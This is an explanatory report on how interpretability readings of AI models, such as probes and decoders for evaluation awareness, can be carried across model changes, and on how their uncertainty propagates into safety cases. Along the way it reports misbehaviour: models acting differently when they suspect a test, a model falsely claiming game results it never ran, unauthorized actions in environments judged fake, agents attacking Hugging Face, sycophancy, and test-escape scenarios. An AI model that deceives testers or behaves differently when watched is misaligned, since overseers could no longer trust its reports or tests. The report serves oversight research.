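With 300 texts, every activation becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers end to end before computing the angles, so nobody has to decide which layers correspond. A probe trained on one model's angles can then run on another model without any labels for the new model, once it has processed the same 300 texts.

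The table shows AUROC as a percentage, where 50 is chance. For each model, the researchers chose the probe that worked best on the other models in the pool.

| Task | Probe from the same model | Probe from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two answers is right (MMLU) | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Which of two answers is right (TruthfulQA) | 89.1 | 73.1 |
| Unsafe replies (BeaverTails) | 94.9 | 86.4 |
| Unsafe replies (Toxic-chat) | 87.5 | 83.6 |
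| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 81.8 | 78.0 |

They also moved an MMLU probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. It scored 94.8, against 96.0 for a probe trained on the large model itself. This transfer is very useful for developing probes cheaply, but much less useful for linking old and new readings, because probes trained and tested on the small model scored only 68.2. The same probe performed much worse on the small model than on the large one, so a given output would not be equally strong evidence on both. Transfer from the large model to the small one was near chance.

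Some transfers failed outright. Transferred probes for correct maths solutions scored 52.4 on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached 78.5, so the information was present in the model's internal states. A developer without labels for the new model could not have detected this failure, and Bakker and Louizos leave predicting such failures to future work.

### Better alignment, worse transfer

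In November 2026, Alpman reported a competing method that runs 600 neutral sentences through both models, finds the rotation that best lines up the two sets of activations, and applies that rotation to the old probe. On six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, the rotated probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC on three of the four main tasks and 86% on the fourth. In the same tests, they beat relative representations by 11 to 19 points.

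Probes transferred with more flexible maps did worse than those transferred with a rotation, with an AUROC of 81 to 85 compared with 88, although the flexible maps reproduced the 600 sentences more closely. Their average cosine similarity was 0.66 to 0.71, compared with 0.60 for the rotation. Increasing the number of sentences to 20,000 did not change the ranking.

The problem Alpman describes closely resembles the one with regression in exams. Nearly all the variation in neutral text (97%) lies along a quarter of the directions in activation space, but the probes also use the other directions, which contain 40% of the maths probe's strength. A map that minimizes prediction error shrinks whatever it cannot predict well. One of the maps, a form of regression, shrank the weakest quarter of directions seven times as much as the strongest. A rotation preserves all lengths, at least within the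 directions the sentences cover, so it can be reversed. A close fit on the texts used to build a bridge is therefore poor evidence that the bridge preserves the property an auditor cares about.

Most of these successes involve properties of the text, such as whether a request is harmful, that don't depend on which model reads it, whereas evaluation awareness is a property of the model. The nearest case in Alpman's study is sycophancy, where the label records whether a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Transfer was worse here, falling from 82 to 62 for one type of probe and from 78 to 71 for another. The models often gave in to the user on different prompts (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so part of the fall reflects a real difference between models. Separating that part from a failure of the probe requires labels for both models.

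Longer chains are riskier. When Alpman moved probes through an intermediate model, the typical chain kept at least 96% of the performance of a direct transfer, but the worst kept only 47%. Averaging probes from several other model families closed about 40% of the remaining gap on three tasks. Dorans and colleagues likewise prefer linking to several old tests rather than one. Averaging requires care, though, because averaging thromboplastin standards that had drifted apart only mixed their errors.

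Even a well-transferred probe needs a new threshold. When Alpman set one to give 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from a different dataset, the actual rate was 31%. A probe trained directly on the new model had a rate of 27%, so the main problem was the choice of prompts.

If the labeled texts still exist, Alpman usually advises training a new probe on them instead of transferring the old one. A transferred probe was only as good as one trained on about 4 to 57 labeled examples from the new model, depending on the task. Retraining also shortens the traceability chain, because it links every probe directly to the same labels instead of to the previous probe. Retraining on the old labels does not work for properties of the model, because those labels describe the old model's behavior.

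### Weights can be copied exactly

The period in which old and new can be compared is temporary for physical standards but can last indefinitely for AI models, because a model's weights are a file that can be copied exactly and verified with checksums. A developer who keeps the file can take new measurements of a 2026 model in 2046, using instruments that don't exist yet. BIPM can still weigh the retired kilogram prototype, but only in its present condition, and any copy of it has its own mass.

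To repeat an old reading, the developer needs both the weights and the exact sequence of tokens, including the system prompt and the hidden formatting around each message, because activations depend on all of these. The developer should feed the stored transcript back through the model rather than generate a new one. Different chips and software round numbers slightly differently, which can change which word the model picks and so everything after it.

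Keeping the old model also makes the hardest bridge easier, because the developer can fit the new type of decoder to the old model. In the running example, suppose the new grader and threshold change the March figure from 12% to 5%, a November-style decoder trained on the March model gives 6%, and the new model's reading is 4%. Only the change from 6% to 4% compares two models, and it also includes any difference between the two separately trained decoders.

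Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models, safety, users' attachment to models and the models' possible welfare. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other labs.

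The commitment does not mention decoders, graders or stored activations. It may not cover unreleased checkpoints, such as the early versions of Opus 4.6 that switched languages. It also does not guarantee access. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies, and says the company hopes to make past models available again at some point.

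OpenAI's July 2026 incident shows how much access matters. AI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let outside investigators study what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either, because it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the incident. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's describes anyone reading the model's internal states.

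It is understandable for a developer to restrict such a model, but the developer could forbid every use except feeding stored transcripts through it to read its activations, which requires no tools or network connection. METR wants broader access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it says investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior.

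### When the old model is gone

What someone can do without the old model depends on which records survive.

| What survives | What is still possible |
|---|---|
| Activations from the old transcripts, and the old decoder | Repeat the old reading, or train new probes on the stored activations |
| The old probe, and activations for a few hundred neutral texts | Fit a rotation and move the probe to a new model |
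| Labeled texts | Train a new probe on the new model |
| The decoder's descriptions | Apply a new grader |
| The grader's separate verdicts | Apply a new threshold or counting rule |
| The published percentage | Quote it, with its date and method |

These records take little storage. If an activation has 8,000 numbers of two bytes each, 600 neutral sentences at one layer take up about 10 MB. The activations behind an any-of-50 reading of 1,000 transcripts take up 0.8 GB. A probe trained on angles from the start needs even less, because after training it can be moved to a new model without the old model's activations.

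But stored activations cannot replace the model. Researchers need an old model's weights to fit a Jacobian lens to it, steer it, or build an autoencoder of the published kind for it.

Training a new model to imitate the old model's transcripts would not restore the old model's internal states. Szablewski and colleagues made distilled copies that kept the originals' habits, but the copies' internal states were much harder to read.

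If only the percentage is left, nobody can convert it. The developer can still report it, but should mark a break in the series where the instrument changed, so that readers don't assume the drop from 12% to 4% reflects a change in the model.

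## How does uncertainty propagate when a convention is retired?

A developer who has run a bridging study can convert old readings to the new convention. But the conversion introduces an error that affects every comparison between a reading from before the change and one from after it. Metrologists have a general law for how such errors combine.

### The law of propagation

In the chain of three weighings, the uncertainties combined as the root of a sum of squares. That rule is a special case of a law in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), which JCGM (2008) publishes. The first step is to write the result y as a function of everything it depends on:

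y = f(x₁, x₂, …, x_N).

Each input xᵢ has an estimate and a standard uncertainty u(xᵢ). It also has a coefficient cᵢ, which is how much y changes when xᵢ rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. The law is then

u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ ρᵢⱼ u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ),

where the second sum covers every pair of inputs and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between their errors, from −1 to 1. If the errors are independent, the second sum is zero. If every coefficient is also 1 or −1, the simple rule is all that remains.

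The second sum can matter a great deal. In an example from JCGM, a technician calibrates ten 1,000 Ω resistors against the same standard, whose uncertainty is 0.1 Ω, and connects them in series. An error in the standard shifts all ten resistors in the same direction, so the total has an uncertainty of 10 × 0.1, or 1 Ω. If the errors were independent, it would be √10 × 0.1, or 0.32 Ω. In a difference, one of the coefficients is negative and a shared error cancels, as it did for two objects weighed on one balance. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), an introduction to the series of guides, warns that ignoring such dependencies can break a traceability chain.

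The GUM deals with quantities, and Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) point out in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* that the existing guides do not address categories, such as a classifier's output. The percentage of transcripts that a decoder flags is a quantity, so the GUM's law of propagation of uncertainty applies to it. Its uncertainty comes from incorrect flags as well as sampling error.

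### Correcting a rate for wrong flags

Suppose a detector flags a share Se of the transcripts that really show evaluation awareness (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves a share Sp of the others unflagged (its specificity). If the true rate is p, the flagged rate is

r = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p),

where the second term is the false flags. Solving for p gives

p = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

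Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to correct surveys for errors in medical tests. It fails when Se + Sp = 1, because the detector is then as likely to flag a transcript without awareness as one with it.

The natural language autoencoder's reading on SWE-bench Verified is 26%. Its noise floor of 4% on Claude Code transcripts suggests a specificity of 0.96. Its sensitivity is unknown because nobody has a set of transcripts in which the model certainly believed it was in a test, so 0.80 is an assumption. The corrected rate is (0.26 − 0.04) / 0.76, or about 29%. With the same sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, it would be about 23%. The raw reading could therefore be too low or too high, depending on whether missed cases outnumber false flags.

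The specificity comes from only 50 transcripts, and the 95% confidence interval for the floor runs from about 0.5% to 14%. Across that range, the corrected rate falls from 32% to 18%. Lowering the assumed sensitivity to 0.60, with specificity at 0.96, raises the corrected rate to 39%.

The formula can also give impossible answers. The decoder flagged fewer than 1% of transcripts on claude.ai, and correcting that figure with the same error rates would give about −4%. According to *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, a result below 0 or above 1 can mean that the assumed error rates are wrong or do not carry over to the sample. With so few transcripts flagged, the specificity on claude.ai has to be about 99% or higher. Either the 4% floor on Claude Code was partly due to chance, or the specificity depends on the kind of transcript.

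Correcting a rate usually makes it less precise. Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly given negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard uncertainty of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's specificity, which the validation study estimated from only 32 people. Testing more pregnant women would therefore have reduced the uncertainty much less than validating the test on more people without HIV.

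If the same instrument takes two readings with the same error rates, the false flags cancel from the difference:

p₂ − p₁ = (r₂ − r₁) / (Se + Sp − 1).

When two readings have the same error rates, a developer needs to know those error rates only roughly to tell whether the rate being measured went up. Retiring a convention removes this advantage, because the readings before and after the change have different error rates.

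### When simulation is needed

The law of propagation treats f as a straight line near the estimate. A supplement to the GUM (JCGM, 2008) lists cases in which this approximation may not be good enough, including strongly curved formulas, lopsided distributions, and results about as small as their uncertainty. The HIV survey is an example of the last case, since two standard uncertainties on either side of 2.4% give a range from −5% to 10%, although a rate cannot be negative.

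The alternative is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a plausible value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the uncertainty, and it can be lopsided. If several inputs share an error, the program draws that error once per round and uses the same value for all of them. Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie used this method for surveys in which the sensitivity and specificity are uncertain. The analyst still has to decide how to handle draws that imply a negative rate. JCGM treats simulation as the standard for checking the law of propagation of uncertainty, so the law's simpler calculation is acceptable if the two agree closely enough.

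A curved formula can also shift the estimate itself. JCGM published an amendment on this point in 2026, which *Amending an inconsistency in JCGM 100:2008 (GUM 1995 with minor corrections)* (Bich and Pennecchi, 2025) describes as the first in thirty years. In one of the paper's examples, the result is x₁² + x₂², and both inputs have an estimate of zero and an uncertainty of 0.005. The ordinary law gives a result of zero with no uncertainty, because both sensitivity coefficients are zero at that point. The correct result is 0.00005, with an uncertainty of the same size.

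For inputs with independent normal errors, the draft of the amendment, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), adds this term to the estimate:

½ Σ (∂²f/∂xᵢ²) u²(xᵢ).

The any-of-50 rule is also a curved formula. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of descriptions, with a standard uncertainty of half a percentage point, and its errors are independent. The expected rate of falsely flagged transcripts is 39.5% without the extra term and 37.6% with it. This 1.9-point adjustment hardly matters here because the rate's uncertainty is about 15 percentage points.

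### One bridge

The example in the rest of this discussion is invented. An old convention flags 20% of 200 transcripts from model 1. Later, the new convention flags 30% of 200 transcripts from model 2. The rise is 0.10, and its sampling uncertainty is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 200 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 0.043.

A rise of 10 points with an uncertainty of 4.3 looks like fairly good evidence that model 2 is more suspicious.

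Before retiring the old convention, however, the developer ran a bridging study on 300 other transcripts from model 1. The old convention flagged 45 of them and the new one 63. Both flagged 33, so the new convention alone flagged 30 and the old one alone flagged 12. The offset between the conventions and its uncertainty are

b = (30 − 12) / 300 = 0.06,

u(b) = √(30 + 12 − (30 − 12)² / 300) / 300 = 0.021.

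If the developer had given each convention its own 300 transcripts, the offset would have had an uncertainty of 0.031. Sharing the transcripts reduces that uncertainty because the two rates then have a correlation of 0.54, and the second sum in the law is negative when one rate is subtracted from another that is positively correlated with it.

The corrected rise is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, with an uncertainty of √(0.043² + 0.021²) = 0.048. More than half of the apparent rise came from the change of convention, and the rest is smaller than its uncertainty.

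A developer might publish the original 10 points with a wider uncertainty instead of applying the correction. JCGM advises against this when the effect is known and significant. The wider range might include the true value, but its center would still be 6 points too high.

The developer needs the bridge only because the 300 transcripts come from different evaluations than the original 200. If they had come from the same evaluations, the developer could have compared the new convention's rate on model 1 directly with its rate on model 2.

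### Applying the bridge to another model

The developer measured the offset on model 1 but is using it to correct a comparison with model 2. The offset depends on both the conventions' error rates and how many transcripts really show awareness, so it can be different on model 2 even if the error rates stay the same.

Suppose that 20% of the bridging transcripts do, and that the old convention flags 55% of these and 5% of the rest. Two very different new conventions would both produce the measured offset of 6 points:

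| What the new convention does | Real cases flagged | False flags among the rest | Offset in the bridge | Offset on model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds more real cases | 85% | 5% | 6.0 points | 9.4 points |
| Raises more false flags | 55% | 12.5% | 6.0 points | 4.4 points |

The last column follows from the reading of 30% on model 2. In the first case, that reading implies a true rate of 31%, and the old convention would have flagged 20.6%. In the second, it implies a true rate of 41%, and the old convention would have flagged 25.6%. The true rate on model 1 is 30% in both cases, so the same readings could mean a true rise of 1 point or 11. The developer cannot distinguish between these cases with the bridge alone and would need transcripts with known answers.

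The error rates may also change with the model, as the false-alarm rates of frozen probes did after updates. The developer can allow for all of this by adding another input, t, to the formula:

change = r₂ − r₁ − b − t.

The best estimate of t is zero, so t affects only the uncertainty. JCGM recommends adding inputs like t where knowledge is incomplete, and accepts an uncertainty based on judgment, which it calls a Type B evaluation. Suppose the developer thinks the offset on model 2 could differ from 6 points by up to 5 in either direction, with every value in that range equally likely. The standard uncertainty of t is then 5/√3, or about 3 points, and the total becomes √(0.048² + 0.03²) = 0.057.

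| Source | Standard uncertainty | Share of the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Old reading of model 1 | 2.8 points | 25% |
| New reading of model 2 | 3.2 points | 33% |
| Offset measured in the bridge | 2.1 points | 14% |
| Applying the offset to model 2 | 3.0 points | 28% |
| Total | 5.7 points | 100% |

The result is a rise of 4 points, with a two-standard-uncertainty range of −7 to 15. The developer cannot tell from these readings whether model 2 is more suspicious than model 1.

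The fourth line of the table is the weakest, because the 5 points are a guess. JCGM notes that judgment can be as reliable as a statistical estimate based on few observations. That is reasonable for a metrologist who has seen hundreds of resistors drift, but nobody has comparable experience with decoders yet, so the developer should at least publish the reasoning behind the number. If the number comes from how much the offset varied between kinds of transcript in the bridge, part of that variation is sampling error, which the developer must not count twice.

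### More evaluations do not average the error away

Suppose the developer compares the two models on ten evaluations instead of one, each with 200 transcripts per model, and the corrected rises again average 4 points. Dividing the uncertainty of a single comparison by √10 is valid only if the errors in the ten comparisons are independent. It would give an uncertainty of 1.8 points, less than half the rise.

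But all ten comparisons use the same offset. Only the sampling error of the readings shrinks, from 4.3 points to 1.4. If the error in applying the bridge is also the same for all ten, the correct total is

√(0.014² + 0.021² + 0.03²) = 0.039,

which is about the size of the rise itself. This is the mistake that the technician could have made with the ten resistors.

Comparing two readings taken under the same convention doesn't require the bridge. If the new convention later gives 35% on model 3, the developer can compare this directly with the 30% on model 2, provided the convention behaves the same way on both models.

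### Four bridges in a row

Developers may replace graders and decoders often. After four replacements, comparing the latest reading with the first one requires the sum of four offsets. Suppose each offset has an uncertainty of 0.021. If their errors are independent, the bridging part of the uncertainty is

√4 × 0.0213 = 0.043.

If the errors are fully correlated, they add up directly:

4 × 0.0213 = 0.085.

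When every pair of bridges has the same correlation ρ, the bridging part of the uncertainty is 0.0213 × √(4 + 12ρ). This gives 0.043 for independent bridges, 0.067 for a correlation of 0.5, and 0.085 for full correlation, so even a moderate correlation removes much of the benefit of independence.

Sampling errors are independent if each bridge uses its own transcripts, but using the same grader for every bridge can make their errors correlated. If the grader's instructions favor the phrases of older decoders, all four offsets will be wrong in the same direction.

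Estimating a correlation is hard, but JCGM describes a way to avoid it, which is to give the shared cause its own place in the formula. If g is the grader's bias in one bridge and d₁ to d₄ are the separate sampling errors, the total error is

d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + 4g.

The coefficient of g is 4, so the law multiplies its variance by 16. If the uncertainty of g is only 1 point, on top of the sampling uncertainty of 2.1 points per bridge, the bridging part of the total rises from 4.3 to 5.8 points. Another grader with different habits, or some grading by hand, would be a better use of money here than more transcripts, because neither shares all the first grader's biases.

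The uncertainty from applying each bridge to a new model also accumulates. Four such terms of 3 points each contribute 6 points if they are independent and 12 if they are fully correlated. Including the bridges' own errors, assumed independent, and the sampling error of the first and last readings brings the total uncertainty to 8.5 points in the independent case and about 13 in the correlated case. Even in the independent case, a rise over the whole period would have to be about 17 points to exceed twice its uncertainty.

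Some correlations between bridges reduce the combined uncertainty. If two successive bridges use the same transcripts, the middle convention's readings enter the first offset with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign, so their errors cancel when the offsets are added. The developer could use one set of transcripts for all bridges to get this benefit, although the set might become less like the models' current output.

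### What nobody can improve later

While the old convention still works, the developer can reduce the bridge's uncertainty by running more transcripts. Going from 300 to 1,200 would halve it, to about 1.1 points. Once the old convention is gone, no more evidence about the offset can be collected, leaving only the counts of 30 and 12, which better decoders or more readings of model 2 won't change.

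In the example, increasing the number of model 2 transcripts from 200 to 2,000 would reduce the total uncertainty only from 5.7 to 4.8 points. Even an unlimited number would leave 4.6 points, which come from the old reading, the bridge, and the judgment about applying the bridge. Learning more about how offsets vary between models could still reduce the uncertainty from that judgment.

The developer therefore has to decide how large the bridge should be before knowing how often anyone will need it. One reasonable target is to keep the bridge's uncertainty to no more than a third of the sampling uncertainty of a typical comparison, which adds only about 5% to the sampling part of the total. With the numbers above, this would take about 660 transcripts. The developer should also run the old convention on model 2 before retiring it, if possible, to replace the guess of 5 points with a measurement.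 Running it on model 2 is easy for a grader or a threshold but often impossible for a decoder trained on one model.

The developer should publish the counts as well as the final figure. JCGM suggests that people who report a result ask whether they have given enough information for it to "be updated in the future". Someone who later finds a fault in the grader may be able to correct the offset using the counts, but could not do so from the statement "4 points, uncertainty 5.7" alone.

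### Drift is different from sampling error

The calculation so far assumes that the old convention did not change between the original reading and the developer's bridge. Suppose the reading dates from March and the bridge from September, and that the old grader was a model that another company hosted and sometimes updated without notice. The bridge then links the new convention to the old one as it was in September, but the 20% comes from March.

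Unlike sampling error, drift can't be calculated from the data and doesn't shrink as the number of transcripts grows. A grader that has become stricter by September still gives repeatable results, and a larger bridge would only measure the wrong offset more precisely. The BIPM was misled in this way by its working standards for the kilogram, whose error was five times the stated uncertainty.

The developer can measure the drift and subtract it like any other offset. Suppose the developer saved the decoder's descriptions of 500 transcripts and graded them in both March and September. If 10 transcripts gained a flag and 4 lost one, the drift is 1.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty of 0.7. If the grader is a file on the developer's own computers, a checksum can show that it hasn't changed, and running it with the same settings and software should make the drift negligible.

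Without stored descriptions or a checksum, the developer must rely on judgment alone. Adding 1 or 2 points "for drift" is defensible only if someone has measured changes of about that size in similar graders between updates.

### When to write "not comparable"

An analyst can always put a number on an unknown offset. Suppose the developer in the example had no bridge and no records, so the old convention's reading of model 2 could have been anything from 0% to 100%. Treating all these values as equally likely gives an estimate of 50%, with a standard uncertainty of 100/√12, or about 29 percentage points. Compared with the 20% on model 1, that would be a rise of 30 points, with an uncertainty of about 29. The rise comes entirely from using the midpoint of a range that reflects ignorance, but a reader could easily mistake it for a finding.

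No standards body seems to have written a rule for AI readings, but metrologists' definitions suggest one. A developer should publish the difference between two readings only if both are meant to determine the same property and every change between them has either a measured effect or a defensible limit on that effect. If any change fails this test, the right entry for a comparison across it is "not comparable", even if every other change passes. Readings on the same side of that change can still be compared.

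A change with a wide uncertainty can still be reported instead of being marked "not comparable". The rise of 4 points with an uncertainty of 5.7, for example, shows that the change is probably not very large. Some changes are also clear without a bridge. If the new reading had been 60% instead of 30%, and the developer could show that the change of convention accounted for at most 20 points, there would clearly have been a rise. The 20-point limit adds an uncertainty of 20/√3, or 11.5 points, which brings the total to about 12 points for a rise of 40.

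The condition about the property is stricter, because no amount of data can satisfy it. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* points out that people can subtract two quantities only if they are of the same kind. An autoencoder reading counts transcripts in which a description mentions testing, while a Jacobian lens reading might count transcripts in which "fake" ranks among the top ten words. Both are percentages, and a bridge would produce an offset between them, but that offset could differ for every kind of transcript because the instruments respond to different things. Unless there is evidence that both track the same property, the developer should report them as separate series.

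If the offset differs between kinds of transcript, as it did for programming tests and science questions in the earlier example, the developer can still compare each kind separately. The overall entry becomes "not comparable" only if nobody recorded how many transcripts of each kind went into the old reading.

A company whose readings had risen sharply could also use the label to obscure the rise, by replacing its grader, skipping the bridge and declaring the old series not comparable. The entry should therefore state which change broke the link, who decided to make it and whether the old convention still worked at the time. If someone later finds the old descriptions, they can grade them again and replace the label with a number.

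## What does a safety case need from its instruments?

A developer can mark two readings "not comparable" in a table and still rely on comparing them in its argument that the model is safe to use. Readings of internal states are usually several steps removed from the argument's conclusion, so a reader can easily miss how much it depends on them.

Safety cases came to AI from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of parts of possible safety cases for more dangerous future models, and one of the sketches relied on interpretability. Other researchers proposed "dynamic" safety cases, which developers would revise as their systems and evidence changed. By 2026 Anthropic was publishing two kinds of document that serve part of the purpose of a safety case. A risk report covers all of the company's models, and the system card released with each new model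 explains whether that model changes the latest risk report's conclusions.

### Several steps below the conclusion

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims in its argument about misaligned models, one of which is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. That is, Anthropic thinks it would have noticed if a model had dangerous tendencies across a wide range of situations. This claim rests partly on the company's alignment assessment, which relies heavily on tests, and tests are informative only if the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, only partially undermines the assessment.

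A decoder reading of evaluation awareness therefore affects how much the tests can tell us. That affects how likely it is that Anthropic has missed something, and so the overall rating of the risk as "low". Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Mowshowitz is more worried than Anthropic. He thinks evaluation awareness could undermine the tests quite a bit, and a lot more if the model is dangerously misaligned. But he finds the evidence from natural language autoencoders somewhat reassuring on a separate claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

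Later documents rely on this argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, keeps the rating of "low" and refers for the reasons to the August report, which covered events only up to 15 July. Anyone who now found a fault in the decoder would have to trace its effects through both documents. Outside reviewers may not be able to do this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers in that position can check the reasoning, but they can check the instruments only as far as the report describes them.

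### Absence, thresholds and trends

In a safety argument, an internal reading can support the claim that a worrying state is absent, because someone looked for it and did not find it. The reading can also be compared with a threshold carried over from an earlier model, so that the new model counts as acceptable if its reading is no worse than one that was acceptable before. Or it can be part of a trend across several models.

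Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, combines a claim of absence with a comparison to earlier models. Anthropic does not consider any of the issues it found a sign of significant misalignment concerns, and it calls them "consistent with what has been observed in prior models".

The evidence came from an investigator, itself based on Claude, that read transcripts using a natural language autoencoder. It looked for internal states that differed from the model's visible reasoning or went beyond it. In one transcript, the model had no way to run code but reported that its new strategy for a browser game had won decisively "in my runs". The autoencoder's descriptions at that point mentioned "inventing a narrative". The transcript is enough to show that the report was false, but the only sign that the model knew this comes from the autoencoder's descriptions.

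This is useful evidence that such states exist, but weaker evidence that worse ones don't. Anthropic ran the investigator on transcripts that its behavioral monitoring had already flagged as concerning, which is a good way to find problems but leaves out any that the monitoring missed. All the activations in this analysis also came from an early snapshot of the model, which was trained further before release.

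A claim of absence also needs a measured sensitivity, Se (the share of real cases found). Suppose a decoder flags none of n independent transcripts. At 95% confidence, the true rate p could still be as high as the solution of

(1 − Se × p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3 / (n × Se).

With 1,000 transcripts, this limit is about 0.4% if the sensitivity is 80% and about 3% if it is 10%. If nobody has measured the sensitivity, the developer cannot report a limit, however many transcripts the decoder has read.

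### From 32% to 43%

The most informative published trend concerns evaluation awareness and appears in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026) examined the card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Transcripts in which awareness shaped behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 35% |
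| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 43% |

The transcripts come from Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, in which an AI investigator puts the model through many invented scenarios. A second investigator with interpretability tools then reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the readouts show no sign of the state. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the state is unconnected to anything the model does. A transcript counts towards the percentage if it scores 6 or higher, which requires the readouts to connect the state to "a concrete choice or action".

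The 43% therefore combines how often the model suspects a test with how often suspicion affects what it does. The share of transcripts in which the model suspected a test could be much higher, because a suspicion that changed nothing would score 5 at most. A reading of 36% could mean that the model was suspicious in 60% of transcripts and acted on it in 60% of those. If either figure then rose to 72%, the reading would be 43%, so the same increase could mean that the model has become better at spotting tests or that its behavior has come to depend more on whether it spots them.

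The older models' figures also need explanation. The white-box sections of Anthropic's July and September cards, which cover the models' internals, describe a related pipeline but give no such percentages. The July card is the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| | Opus 5 card, July | Mythos 5.1 card, September | Mythos 5.2 card, November, as cheema describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Natural language autoencoder | Natural language autoencoder | "Interpretability tools" |
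| Transcripts | Flagged as concerning, largely from an early snapshot | Flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot | Automated behavioral audit |
| Scoring | Themes grouped by Claude, with human review | Themes, plus a five-point rating of how much the state reveals about motives | Judge's score from 1 to 10 |
| Share of transcripts | None given | None given | 43%, and 32% to 36% for earlier models |

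Anthropic must therefore have calculated the 32% and 35% separately, probably by running the newer pipeline on the older models. If so, that was the right choice, because it applies one scoring rule to the whole series.

But the same scoring rule can be used with different instruments. If the November tools include a natural language autoencoder, each model needs its own. Suppose awareness shaped behavior in half the transcripts for both Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, and there were no false flags. If the older model's decoder found 72% of these cases and the newer model's found 86%, the readings would rise from 36% to 43% only because the decoders differed.

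For the September audit, Anthropic added scenarios about models escaping from their test environments. These could also explain part of the difference if the figure for Opus 5 comes from transcripts made in July and the later figures come from the extended audit. A reader would want to know whether the same versions of the investigator and judge handled all four models. In the July and September cards, Anthropic calls the investigator "Claude-based" but does not say which Claude it was or how many transcripts it read.

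More transcripts make it easier to distinguish the smaller steps from chance. Anthropic's September audit included about 4,100 investigations per model. With that many independent transcripts, the rise from 36% to 43% has a sampling uncertainty of 1.1 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 400 per model, the uncertainty would be 3.4 points and the evidence much weaker. The difference between 35% and 36% is within sampling error in either case.

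Anthropic's pipeline evidently detected more awareness-driven behavior in Mythos 5.2 than in its predecessors. The most likely explanation is that the model itself changed, and a separate behavioral experiment described below is part of the evidence for this. But the series alone can't show how much of the 7-point rise comes from the model.

Two earlier figures don't belong in the same series as the four from November, even though together they rise smoothly (26, 29, 32, 35, 36, 43%), because they count different things. The November figures count transcripts in which suspicion of a test shaped a choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' 26% for Opus 4.6 on programming problems counts transcripts with at least one flag among 50 descriptions. The 29% counts private suspicion. It comes from Anthropic's white-box analysis in April, which, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary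 of findings on the subject, found that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. With a perfect instrument, those transcripts would score 29% or less under the November rule, because not every suspicion affects behavior.

### Does awareness make the tests look better or worse?

In a post, cheema argues that confusing wording and incomplete disclosure leave the prevalence of evaluation awareness "surprisingly unclear", and that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of its effect on the model's behavior.

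The criticism about behavior is the more serious one for a safety case. In some transcripts in the September card for Mythos 5.1, the model seems to think that it is in a test, never mentions it, and behaves well. In others it seems to think that the environment is fake and takes an unauthorized action. A score of 6 or higher can result whether awareness improves the model's behavior or makes it careless. If the first effect is more common, the tests make the model look safer than it is, but if the second is more common, they could make it look more dangerous than it would be in a setting it believed was real.

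A simple formula shows why this matters. Let a be the share of test transcripts in which awareness affects the model, and let r₁ and r₀ be its rates of misbehavior with and without that effect. The rate that the tester observes is

r = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀,

so r₀ = (r − a × r₁) / (1 − a). Suppose the tester observes misbehavior in 2% of transcripts.

| Share affected by awareness | Misbehavior when affected | Implied misbehavior otherwise |
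|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| 43% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
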